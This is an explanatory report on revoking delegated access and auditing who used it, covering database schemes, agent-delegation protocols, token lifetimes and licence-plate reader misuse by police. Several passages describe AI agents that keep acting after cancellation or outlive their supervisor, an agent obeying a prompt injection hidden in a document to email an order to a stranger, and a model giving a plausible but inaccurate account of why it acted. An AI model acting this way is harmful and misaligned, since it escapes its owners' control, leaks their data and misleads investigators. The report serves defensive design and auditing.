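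If a user made the same grant twice, the original scheme kept only the earlier date. Suppose the freight company granted the warehouse access again on 20 March, after receiving the broker's grant. The warehouse should then keep its access after 1 April, but the system would have stored only the 8 March grant and would cut the warehouse off. In 1978 the computer scientist Ronald Fagin showed that the scheme could wrongly deny people access, and corrected it by storing repeated grants separately.

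The manufacturer may also dislike the correct result, perhaps because it wanted the freight company to lose access too and had forgotten about the broker. Griffiths and Wade acknowledged that an owner couldn't predict who would keep access, because it couldn't see everyone's other grants. They suggested optional labels. If the manufacturer had labelled its grant to the supplier, and the supplier had used the same label for the freight company, revoking the labelled grant would remove both. The freight company would keep its separate grant from the broker, but that grant could no longer preserve any access passed on under the label.

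Recursive revocation can also remove too much access. In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) describe an employee who is promoted and no longer needs some permissions. Revoking them recursively also removes the access that the employee had given to colleagues, which someone must then grant again. They propose a second kind of revocation that affects only the named user, and recommend that databases offer both. The second kind would suit the promotion but not the manufacturer's quarrel, because the auditor would keep its access.

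They also propose explicit denials. Ordinary revocation takes a right away but doesn't stop another authorised user from giving it back, perhaps by mistake. A denial overrides every grant the user has or later receives. The manufacturer could use one to keep the supplier out even if the customs broker tried to let it back in, and could lift the denial later without reissuing the old grants.

### Withdrawing one delegation between agents

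AI agents that belong to several companies have no shared database to handle the withdrawal of access. Suppose the supplier's assistant and the customs broker's assistant both give jobs to a route-planning agent, which uses a mapping agent. If the supplier's assistant then withdraws its delegation and the software removes everything downstream, the broker loses a route planner it was still entitled to use.

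Revocation can also remove too little access. Suppose the broker isn't involved and the mapping agent belongs to another company. If the supplier's software revokes access only within its own systems, it may cut off the route planner but leave the mapping agent with access it should have lost.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, call these mistakes over-revocation and under-revocation. Their system withdraws a single delegation, which is one arrow e in the graph G of all delegations. If reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, the agents that should lose access are

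reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

When a delegation is withdrawn, an agent loses access if it had a valid path before the withdrawal and has none after it. A route planner, for example, keeps its access as long as the broker's delegation to it is valid. Agents can't keep access just by delegating to each other in a circle, because every valid path has to begin at a trusted starting point.

This rule does not depend on the order in which the grants were made. In the order table example, VERA would let the warehouse keep its access because a path still runs from the manufacturer through the broker and the freight company. System R would remove the warehouse's access. Either result is defensible, but companies that share agents need to agree on one.

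The companies also need a way to check a revocation without a central server. In VERA, the organisation behind each delegation signs it, and only that organisation can sign its withdrawal. The receiving agent's organisation signs a list of every delegation the agent has accepted. A service can then use these signed records to check who has lost access. Without the list, somebody could leave out the broker's delegation and make it look as if the route planner had lost access.

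If the supplier and the broker withdraw their delegations to the route planner at the same time, software that handles each withdrawal separately may treat the other delegation as still in place. The route planner would then keep its access although nobody authorises it. VERA avoids this by calculating the effect of the whole batch of withdrawals together. In tests on random graphs, handling withdrawals one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

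Liu and colleagues also ran 25 variants of agent workflows, 20 times each, using the agent-building framework LangGraph. In the 320 withdrawals where the agent concerned had another source of access, VERA always preserved its access, while removing everything downstream always cut it off. VERA calculates exactly what the researchers had defined as the right answer, so its perfect score is less informative than the scores of the alternatives. Across 1,960 withdrawals, removing everything downstream gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and staying within one organisation did so 49.0% of the time. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, though, so the figures for real companies might be very different.

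Rechecking the complete graph also gave the right answer in all 1,960 cases, but VERA doesn't require a service to have it. VERA's proofs were about two-thirds the size of the full signed record.

VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough. A job that needs approval from both the supplier and the broker would require a different rule. VERA also does not specify how companies notify each other of a withdrawal, or what happens to work an agent has already started.

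Unfinished work is a problem even when the shared agent should keep running. The route planner may still have one of the supplier's jobs in its queue after the supplier's access is withdrawn. If it finishes that job using the broker's permission, the supplier has in effect kept its access.

### Why stopping an agent may not end its authority

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how every visible sign can suggest that an agent has stopped while its work continues. In the order example, suppose the supplier's assistant reserves space on a cargo flight and queues a message to confirm the booking later. The supplier then cancels the task, gets an acknowledgement, revokes the assistant's token and sees the assistant's process end. But the message is still in the queue, so another program picks it up and confirms the booking.

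| Sign that the work has stopped | What may remain |
|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | Work already under way, and tasks passed to other agents |
| The agent's process ends | Remote jobs, scheduled triggers and credentials the agent created |
| The issuer revokes the token | Credentials derived from it, and requests that services have already accepted |
| One service has no work left | A message on its way from another service |

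In both MCP and A2A, cancellation is a request for cooperation. An A2A agent has to try to cancel, but some of the underlying work may continue. This is sensible, because no protocol could guarantee to undo a booking that a carrier has already confirmed. But it means the supplier can't treat the acknowledgement as proof that all the work has stopped.

### The root-scoped quiescence protocol

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a way to get such proof. They use *root* for an original source of authority, such as the manufacturer's grant to the supplier, and *quiescence* for the state in which nothing can take a new action under it. Their protocol works as follows:

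1. A permanent ledger records that the grant has ended. This is the *cut*. From then on, nobody can issue or extend access under the old grant. The ledger also fixes a list of the services that the grant could reach and the messages already sent under it.
2. Each service on the list sets up a barrier of its own and rejects any later request under the old grant. News of the cut takes time to arrive, so a service may accept some requests after the cut but before its barrier. It has to produce a receipt for each of them.
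3. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identifier, and its sending must match exactly one outcome: a service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
4. A shared agent can continue a job only if its records switch the job to another current grant that doesn't depend on the old one. The switch can't change the operation or widen its effects.
5. A verifier checks all the evidence and gives a verdict.

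The third step is necessary because two services can both be idle while a request is still in transit between them. A booking service might report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and an airline might report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports would be true, but the booking could still go through.

The verdict is *quiescent* if the evidence is complete and shows that nothing can take a new action under the old grant. It is *not quiescent* if the verifier finds something still active, such as an open job or an undelivered message. If evidence is missing or contradictory and nothing is known to be active, the verdict is *indeterminate*. An indeterminate verdict doesn't change just because time passes without any visible activity.

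Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly declares a grant quiescent if several assumptions hold. The most demanding are probably that the list of services is complete and that every protected action must pass a barrier. The protocol can't certify that the grant has ended if a service offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, which may be true of many business services today.

All 17 tests of the protocol came out as expected. The most useful ones compared what happened to an action that an agent had already scheduled. With only a cancellation, the action went through after the acknowledgement. With a cut but no barrier, it still went through. With both a cut and a barrier, the barrier blocked it, even after a restart and when a second program was working from out-of-date records. Since everything else was the same, this is good evidence that the barrier is what stopped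 the action.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the test records in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints so that the changes wouldn't be obvious, and the checker rejected all 44.

However, the tests used a ledger in local files rather than live services, and the "actions" were harmless records. Labels such as MCP and A2A referred only to types of service. The results therefore don't show whether a real airline or booking company could supply the receipts, how long a verdict would take, or how often it would be indeterminate. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and the expected outcomes, so a perfect score can't rule out failures they didn't think of.

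### Token lifetimes and the longest exposure

A much simpler approach is to give agents short-lived tokens. Let L be the lifetime of a token and D the longest time a withdrawal notice takes to reach the authorisation server. If services check only the expiry time, the server may issue one last token just before the notice arrives, and somebody can then use the old access for up to D + L after the withdrawal.

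With active revocation, the owner also tells the services to stop accepting tokens that haven't expired. If that instruction reaches them within D as well, the longest exposure is just D.

| Token lifetime | Delay | Longest exposure with expiry alone | Longest exposure with active revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
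| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 1 minute |

Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the exposure time by the rate of operations. For the case in the first row, an agent that makes 200 requests a minute could make 13,000 requests during the exposure time with expiry alone, and 1,000 with active revocation.

Active revocation looks better in every row, but it works only if the message reaches the service. A service that loses its connection for a day may keep accepting a revoked token all day unless the token expires first. Expiry works without a message, so it makes sense to use both, with expiry as the backstop.

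Short token lifetimes have drawbacks. An agent with five-minute tokens has to renew them 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for one-hour tokens. If the authorisation server failed for ten minutes, every agent that relies on it for five-minute tokens would stop. Short-lived access tokens also achieve little if the owner forgets to cancel the refresh token.

The calculation covers only new requests. A service might accept a request in the last minute before the token expires and carry it out the following week, so the exposure also includes the longest delay before any accepted job takes effect. System R had a small version of this problem. It checked a user's rights to a table once per transaction, so a revocation made after the check had no effect until the transaction ended.

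### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Sometimes nobody withdraws the access. For example, the supplier's assistant might crash after asking another agent to look for flights, and that agent might keep searching or even book one. *Stop Means Stop*, a study of agent frameworks cited by Zhu and Wang, found that some tasks kept running after a cancellation or timeout, and others ran again.

One remedy is a *heartbeat* credential, which expires unless the supervising agent keeps renewing it. If each renewal lasts ten minutes, the flight-booking agent loses access within ten minutes of the assistant crashing. A short network fault could also end a legitimate overnight job, so the supplier might want longer renewal periods for agents that only read data than for agents that can spend money.

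A heartbeat shows that the supervisor is running, but the supervisor may no longer be authorized to continue. If the planner leaves the supplier and nobody switches off her assistant, it could keep renewing its sub-agents' credentials for months. Each renewal should therefore also require that her original grant still be valid.

The supplier has even less control if the orphaned agent belongs to the freight company. The supplier can stop renewing the credentials it issued, but the agent may have others, so the supplier would have to ask the freight company to stop the agent.

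### Withdrawals in Richmond and Greeley

Withdrawing access is easier in one respect for police departments that use Flock, because a single company runs the system that holds the data. An administrator still has to notice the problem, but can then remove a partner without waiting for a chain of companies to relay the change.

In February 2025, an analyst at the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asked the police in Richmond, Virginia, for access to their license plate readers, and an administrator agreed. The City of Richmond's *ATF Access to RPD License Plate Readers Terminated* (2025) explains that the ATF had no active role in immigration enforcement at the time, but that its mission changed in March, while its access stayed the same.

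The analyst searched for 49 plates and received more than 400 results. Fourteen of the plates were linked to the kind of cases that Homeland Security Investigations pursues in immigration enforcement. The ATF admitted the searches broke the police department's rules, but said they all concerned criminal activity.

On 11 June, Flock alerted a new administrator to two of the searches, which had reached Illinois data with "ICE" in the query. The administrator ended the analyst's access within five minutes of realising what had happened, and the department then barred all federal agencies.

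The analyst had kept the access for about four months, so a faster way to revoke it would have made almost no difference. An end date on the grant or a review when the ATF's mission changed might have helped. The administrator who had approved the access had since left the department, which probably made the access easier to overlook.

The ban on federal agencies ended their direct access, but officers could still pass data on. WTVR's *Richmond police sergeant loses Flock access after policy violation* (2026) reported that a sergeant had given an image of a vehicle to an FBI agent investigating a homicide in Washington, D.C. The request had nothing to do with immigration. A routine audit found the violation, and the sergeant lost access to the system. The local prosecutor declined to bring charges.

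The police chief, Rick Edwards, appreciated the sergeant's willingness to help but said that sharing even one vehicle's data with federal partners was prohibited. Axios' *Richmond police defend Flock cameras as backlash grows* (2026) also quotes his view that Virginia law allows only the state's own law enforcement agencies to use the cameras. The image reached the FBI even though the ban was backed by a setting and, in Edwards's view, by state law.

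In May 2026, Richmond went further. WTVR (2026) reported that the city's police would stop sharing Flock data with any Virginia jurisdiction that had a 287(g) agreement, under which local officers help ICE enforce immigration law. This cuts off partners that are especially likely to pass data to ICE. But it covers only formal agreements that Richmond can find out about, so it would miss a department whose officers help ICE informally.

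In a broader change, police in Greeley, Colorado, had stopped sharing plate data with all out-of-state and national sources by 9 September 2026, according to *Greeley police halt out-of-state, national plate-data sharing* (2026), which The NoCo Herald generated with AI from a police announcement. The department also introduced monthly audits and began keeping records for 21 days instead of 30.

Greeley's change reduces the number of agencies that can search its data, but it doesn't cover sharing within Colorado. An officer in another Colorado department with access could still run a search on behalf of someone outside the state. *Greeley PD Tightens ALPR Rules, Cuts Out-of-State Data Sharing* (2026), from the activist site DeFlock The USA, notes that the cameras still record everyone who drives past them.

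### Copies that remain after access ends

Turning off sharing blocks a partner's future searches but doesn't delete copies of earlier results. When Richmond removed the ATF analyst's access, more than 400 results had already gone out. The City of Richmond says the ATF agreed to provide more data about the searches, but doesn't mention any agreement to delete the results.

The technical schemes have the same limit. Griffiths and Wade explicitly set aside the problem of authorised users who copied data into tables that others could read. Fifty years later, Zhu and Wang's certificate doesn't cover erasing information that somebody has already seen.

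A shorter retention period limits what a partner can copy. Greeley's new rule lets its remaining partners search up to 21 days of records, down from 30. Greeley's own detectives also lose the older records, which could matter if a victim reports a crime late.

The owner's retention period doesn't apply to copies held elsewhere, such as those the DEA keeps for 90 days. A result that an officer saved in a case file might last for years.

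A sharing agreement can narrow this gap by requiring the partner to delete results after a fixed time, or sooner if the owner ends the agreement. It can also make the partner confirm the deletion in writing, require everyone who received a copy to delete it on the same terms, and list those recipients so the owner knows whom to ask.

Deletion clauses have to make exceptions. Police may need to keep a search result as evidence, and a defendant may need it to challenge the case. The agreement could require the partner to delete everything that isn't part of an open case, but the partner would normally decide what counts as one. The owner also can't inspect the partner's computers to confirm that a file is gone. Written confirmation of the deletion mostly gives the owner something to rely on if the file turns up later.

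For AI agents, a deletion clause would have to cover information copied out of files as well as the files themselves. The freight company's agent may have put an order's delivery date into a booking, an email to a carrier and its own notes for the next task. The freight company could delete every copy of the original order and still have the date in all three places.

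## Recording who used whose access

The manufacturer can't ask the freight company to delete an order until it knows the freight company has that order. The only evidence may be what the manufacturer's own systems recorded when they released the data.

A useful record answers six questions: who first asked, who acted, under which grant, for what purpose, on which resource and with what result. Suppose the supplier's planner asks whether part of order 6 could go by air. Her question passes through the supplier's assistant, the freight company's agent and the MCP server before it reaches the manufacturer's database. The database might record only this:

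```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T11:58:20Z",
  "user": "mcp-server",
  "action": "read",
  "resource": "order-6"
}
```

If the rest of the chain supplied more information, the entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T11:58:20Z",
  "request_id": "7f3a",
  "asked_by": "planner-at-supplier",
  "acted_through": ["supplier-assistant",
                    "freight-company-agent", "mcp-server"],
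  "grant": "supplier-grant-17",
  "purpose": "check whether part of the order can go by air",
  "action": "read",
  "resource": "order-6",
  "result": "weight and delivery date sent to freight-company-agent"
}
```

Both entries are accurate, but the short one would look the same if a competitor had asked the freight company's agent for the order.

Software can fill in most of the long entry from what it observes, but it can't observe the purpose, so that part has to rely on what someone reports. Police search logs show how useful and how unreliable such statements can be.

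### The Riverside log

In 2025 the campaign group Oakland Privacy obtained a Flock audit report from the Riverside County Sheriff's Office in California and gave it to the news organisation CalMatters. The report listed 491,000 searches of the county's licence plate data by Riverside's deputies and other agencies between 28 April and 30 May. Officers had given a reason for each search.

The reporters checked the reasons recorded for each search for the names of federal agencies, and The Markup counted more than 100 illegal searches from entries that mentioned "HSI" or "CBP". Ten agencies had run searches on behalf of ICE, and two sheriff's offices had run some on behalf of CBP or the Border Patrol. A list of the agencies allowed to search Riverside's cameras would not have revealed any of these searches.

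The reason entered for a search was also the only evidence in the log that a federal agency was involved, and its meaning was sometimes unclear. Riverside's deputies entered "hsinvest" for four searches. The sheriff's office said these were for one or more narcotics investigations and did not involve a federal agency, but admitted that some of its deputies' reasons might not meet its policy. The log does not show whether "hsinvest" meant HSI, which federal officer, if any, asked for a search, or what the local officer found and passed on.

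About 64,000 of the searches, or 13%, had vague reasons such as "investigation" or "criminal justice". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy found these more disturbing than the openly federal searches, partly because they could hide more federal searches. The share that were favours for federal agencies could be zero, but even 1% would mean another 640 searches, about six times as many as the reporters could identify.

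About a dozen searches by San Diego County deputies mentioned "Air Bud", a 1997 Disney film, according to KPBS's *Why are CA police illegally sharing license plate data with federal agencies?* (2025). A CalMatters reporter stressed in the programme that the log covered one county for one month.

The San Diego Police Department kept a more useful record. Its annual surveillance report disclosed that the department had shared license plate data with federal agencies 62 times in 2024, so nobody had to infer the recipients from abbreviations. The department stopped sharing the data with those agencies after the state attorney general's office told it that it was probably breaking the law.

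### Weaknesses of stated reasons

EFF later found similar entries in search logs from across the country. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO" and "idk"* (2026) describes EFF's analysis, which also found random strings of letters. The entries date from about 2023 into 2026, and the officers who typed them presumably didn't expect anyone to check.

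In late 2025 Flock began steering officers towards a menu of standard reasons, and many chose "other". A menu makes searches easier to count, but it removes the careless wording that exposed the federal searches in Riverside.

Free text can be hard to search, even for the police. In *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025), Atlanta Community Press Collective reports that it asked the city's police about "ERO assist", which appears to refer to ICE's deportation branch, and about a second phrase, which it had got slightly wrong. The police replied that a search for the two found nothing, although the outlet had records of immigration searches from Atlanta police accounts.

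A case number is better evidence than a stated reason, because a reviewer can open the file and check whether the plate relates to the case. Police policy in Austin, Texas, required a case number, but the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) found searches without one and others that appeared to have no reason. The police then made the reason field compulsory and asked Flock to do the same for case numbers. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, so a reviewer has to open at least a sample of the files.

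A log can identify an account but not the person using it, so even an honest reason for access may appear under the wrong name. In August 2026, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that the accusations included letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026) describes a former sheriff's employee in Effingham County who allegedly used the office's system more than 60 times in three weeks after leaving for another job.

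Atlanta's police have since restricted outside agencies' access and told them to send their requests through authorised task-force officers. An Atlanta officer can now refuse a request, but the log will list only that officer unless the department also records who asked. The DEA's rule that officers must enter the name and agency of the person who asked for the search would solve this, as long as officers followed it.

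### Reforms since Riverside

Flock announced several changes on 13 August 2026. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) promises that Flock will require case codes for all police searches by the end of the year. Officers can bypass the rule in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. Cities will also be able to choose the offences for which outsiders may search their cameras. For example, a city could allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement. This filter depends on officers choosing the true offence.

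Police departments will also have to use Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for unusual search activity. According to Police Magazine, it compares searches with an agency's typical pattern. More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted it voluntarily by August. Flock also plans to automatically suspend users whose activity looks abnormal until an administrator has reviewed it.

The best evidence that recording access works comes from Georgia, where audits have led to dozens of arrests, resignations and suspensions. One audit led to the arrest of a dispatch supervisor in Conyers who had allegedly made more than 30 improper searches between April and July, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026). After firings in Savannah, the city's mayor said "the safeguards worked."

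Most of the misuse reported in such cases was personal, often involving partners or relatives. An officer who looks up the same plate repeatedly creates an obvious pattern. A favour for ICE is harder to spot because it may be a single search with an ordinary-looking reason. In a department that often does such favours, these searches would be part of the typical pattern. Langley calls the results of optional case codes "promising" but gives no figures.

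The headline figures from police audits are also hard to interpret. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that Atlanta's police reviewed 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged 79, which the chief expected to finish investigating within 60 days. In mid-November, *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reported that 99.93% of the searches had complied and that the investigation would take up to 60 more days. The 99.93% includes every search the reviewers did not flag, so it probably includes any with a false but believable reason.

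Even a tiny percentage of searches can be a large number. WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports that an audit in Columbus, Ohio, found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches among almost 20 million, or less than 0.1%. The police said they were working to restrict other agencies' access.

Towns have much less control over audits of outside agencies. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that looks for anomalies and a public transparency page, but DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that none of these cover the outside agencies that search its cameras. Camera owners have been able to check even less since Flock cut details from their network audits in January.

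Of the seven cities the Austin auditor compared in 2025, five audited their licence plate readers, but only Minneapolis and Seattle used auditors from outside the police. Minneapolis's programme operates partly under a state statute, and an independent party audits it every two years. Seattle's inspector general audits the programme there.

Austin's experience shows why an outside review can help. Its police don't share plate data through Flock. They require a written request and a non-disclosure agreement. In late 2024 they granted three such requests through staff at a regional intelligence centre. The police unit responsible for auditing the programme learned of them only late in the city auditor's review.

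### Tracing an agent's action

AI agents' records can be uninformative. Surapani and colleagues use the term *attribution gap* for calls that pass every identity check but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. One common cause, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, is that several agents share a service account.

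To connect the reading of order 6 to the planner's question, the companies could keep records at each step:

1. The supplier's software saves the planner's words and gives her request an identifier.
2. Each agent passes on the identifier when it delegates work. It also records who gave it the task and what permissions came with it.
3. Before a tool call, the software running the agent records the tool, the details of the request and every document the model has read during the task.
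4. The order server records whether it allowed the call, which rule it applied and what it returned.

PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary for such histories, includes the relations "actedOnBehalfOf", for one party acting for another, and "wasDerivedFrom", for information that came from other information. An investigator could start from the order server's entry and follow the "actedOnBehalfOf" links back to the planner and the "wasDerivedFrom" links back to the documents.

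Those documents matter because one of them may have contained a prompt injection. If the agent read forty documents before it emailed the order to a stranger, the record narrows the search to those forty but doesn't show which one caused the email. An investigator could ask the model why it sent the email, but its answer might be a plausible guess. Surapani and colleagues describe a system, PCAS, that records which earlier steps each new step depended on and supports rerunning selected steps. An investigator might use it to rerun the steps without a suspicious delivery note and see whether the agent still sends the email. A single rerun wouldn't prove much, because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next.

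Keeping all these records is expensive, because one task may involve dozens of calls and thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records of risky actions and summaries of the rest. That seems sensible for payments but less so for onward sharing, where a read that looked routine may cause the damage.

### Signatures and tampering

An intruder who takes over an agent may also try to erase the evidence. A common defence is a *hash chain*, in which each record carries a code that depends on everything before it. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function like the one in macaroons, but without a key, then

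hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Changing record 5 changes h₅, and therefore h₆ and every later code. An auditor who has the latest code can repeat the calculation and will get a different answer if anybody has altered an earlier record. But whoever controls the whole log could change record 5 and recalculate all the later codes. The manufacturer therefore needs to regularly store the latest code somewhere outside its control, such as on a public ledger.

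Signatures let outsiders check who made each record. In the Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol, the software captures the person's authorisation at the start of a session, and each agent then adds a signed record of its own step. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can verify the chain of records without contacting the issuer. BlockA2A instead anchors records to a shared ledger, so several companies can check them without trusting one company to keep them.

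Zhu and Wang's checker caught every altered record in their small test, but no such check can detect an action that nobody recorded.

A signature shows that someone with a particular key approved a step, but not that the planner understood what would follow. She approved a question about air freight, and a language model treated sending an order to another company as part of answering it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography can't solve this problem. They suggest asking a person to approve important actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

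### Joining records from several companies

UWCHR's researchers could match the Yakima sheriff's ICE searches with entries in other agencies' audits because Flock had produced all the logs in much the same format. When a chain of agents crosses company boundaries, no single provider produces all the logs in a common format. The supplier may record a conversation number, the freight company a task number and the manufacturer a token number.

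Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match the records by time. Suppose the manufacturer's database answers 50 queries a second, and its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the freight company's. The investigator then has to search a four-second window containing about 200 queries. If most of them came from the MCP server's account, the investigator can do little to narrow them down using the log.

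The records also have to exist at the same time. If the supplier keeps its logs for 30 days and the manufacturer keeps them for a year, the manufacturer can trace a leak it discovers after two months to the freight company but no further. Companies could agree on a common identifier and a minimum retention period when they first connect their agents. But the manufacturer has no agreement with the freight company, so it would have to get these terms through the supplier.

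A company can require complete logs from its own staff, but it can only ask for them from another company, which may be the one at fault.

The law does not yet ensure that there is a record of who used whose access. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but only some agents count as high-risk. Surapani and colleagues note that existing audit rules are generally designed for one application and one transaction, and that European data-protection law provides no shared way to combine evidence from several companies.

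### When the log comes too late

Even a complete log may reveal a violation only after someone has taken the data. In 2026, Georgia investigators arrested a former drug task-force officer who had allegedly misused another department's plate-reader access in 2024 and 2025. Flock's planned lockouts could shorten such delays, but the system can detect a pattern only after some abnormal searches have taken place.

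An agent can do far more damage in that time. If it reads ten orders a second, it could make 864,000 reads between a reviewer's daily checks of the log.

Some of the same information can help prevent a violation if software checks it before the action. Under HDP, a service can reject a request that lacks a valid chain back to a person's authorisation. This would stop an agent without such a chain, but not one given a genuine task that then followed an instruction hidden in a document. To stop the second agent, the service would need rules about what the task allows, like those in CaMeL or Progent. Logs are still useful for finding cases those rules missed, and people who expect a review may behave better.

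### Who may read the log

A detailed log is itself sensitive. Police search records can reveal whom detectives are investigating, and a stalker could use them to learn a victim's plate. 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reports that Flock exposed officers' reasons for their searches, and sometimes the plates, through ordinary search engines. An agent's log may contain the user's full request, personal data from the documents it read, and details of its credentials. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read them and for what purpose, and deleting them on a schedule.

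Secrecy can also hide misuse. The administrator who would review suspicious searches is sometimes the police chief, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that some chiefs have been fired or charged over misuse. One Georgia chief faced charges after searching an ex-girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed odd patterns in audit data, which led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that has sued over plate readers.

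Reporters can do this only if the released data are detailed enough. Van Pelt's *Secret Searches* explains that some agencies publish complete records while others redact key information. Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026) found that Dunwoody, Georgia, released a log with no column for reasons.

Departments could protect drivers without hiding these patterns by replacing each plate with a code that stays the same from search to search. A reporter would see that one deputy had looked up the same car 300 times but not which car it was. Departments would need a secret key to generate the codes, because otherwise anyone could compute the code for every possible plate and look for a match. An outside auditor could hold the full records and check the reasons given for searches against case files.

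Companies need a similar compromise for agents' logs. The manufacturer has good reason to see what the freight company's agent did with order 6, but the agent's full log may also contain other customers' orders and prices. The freight company could release only the entries that carry the manufacturer's grant number. An independent auditor would then have to check that none were missing.
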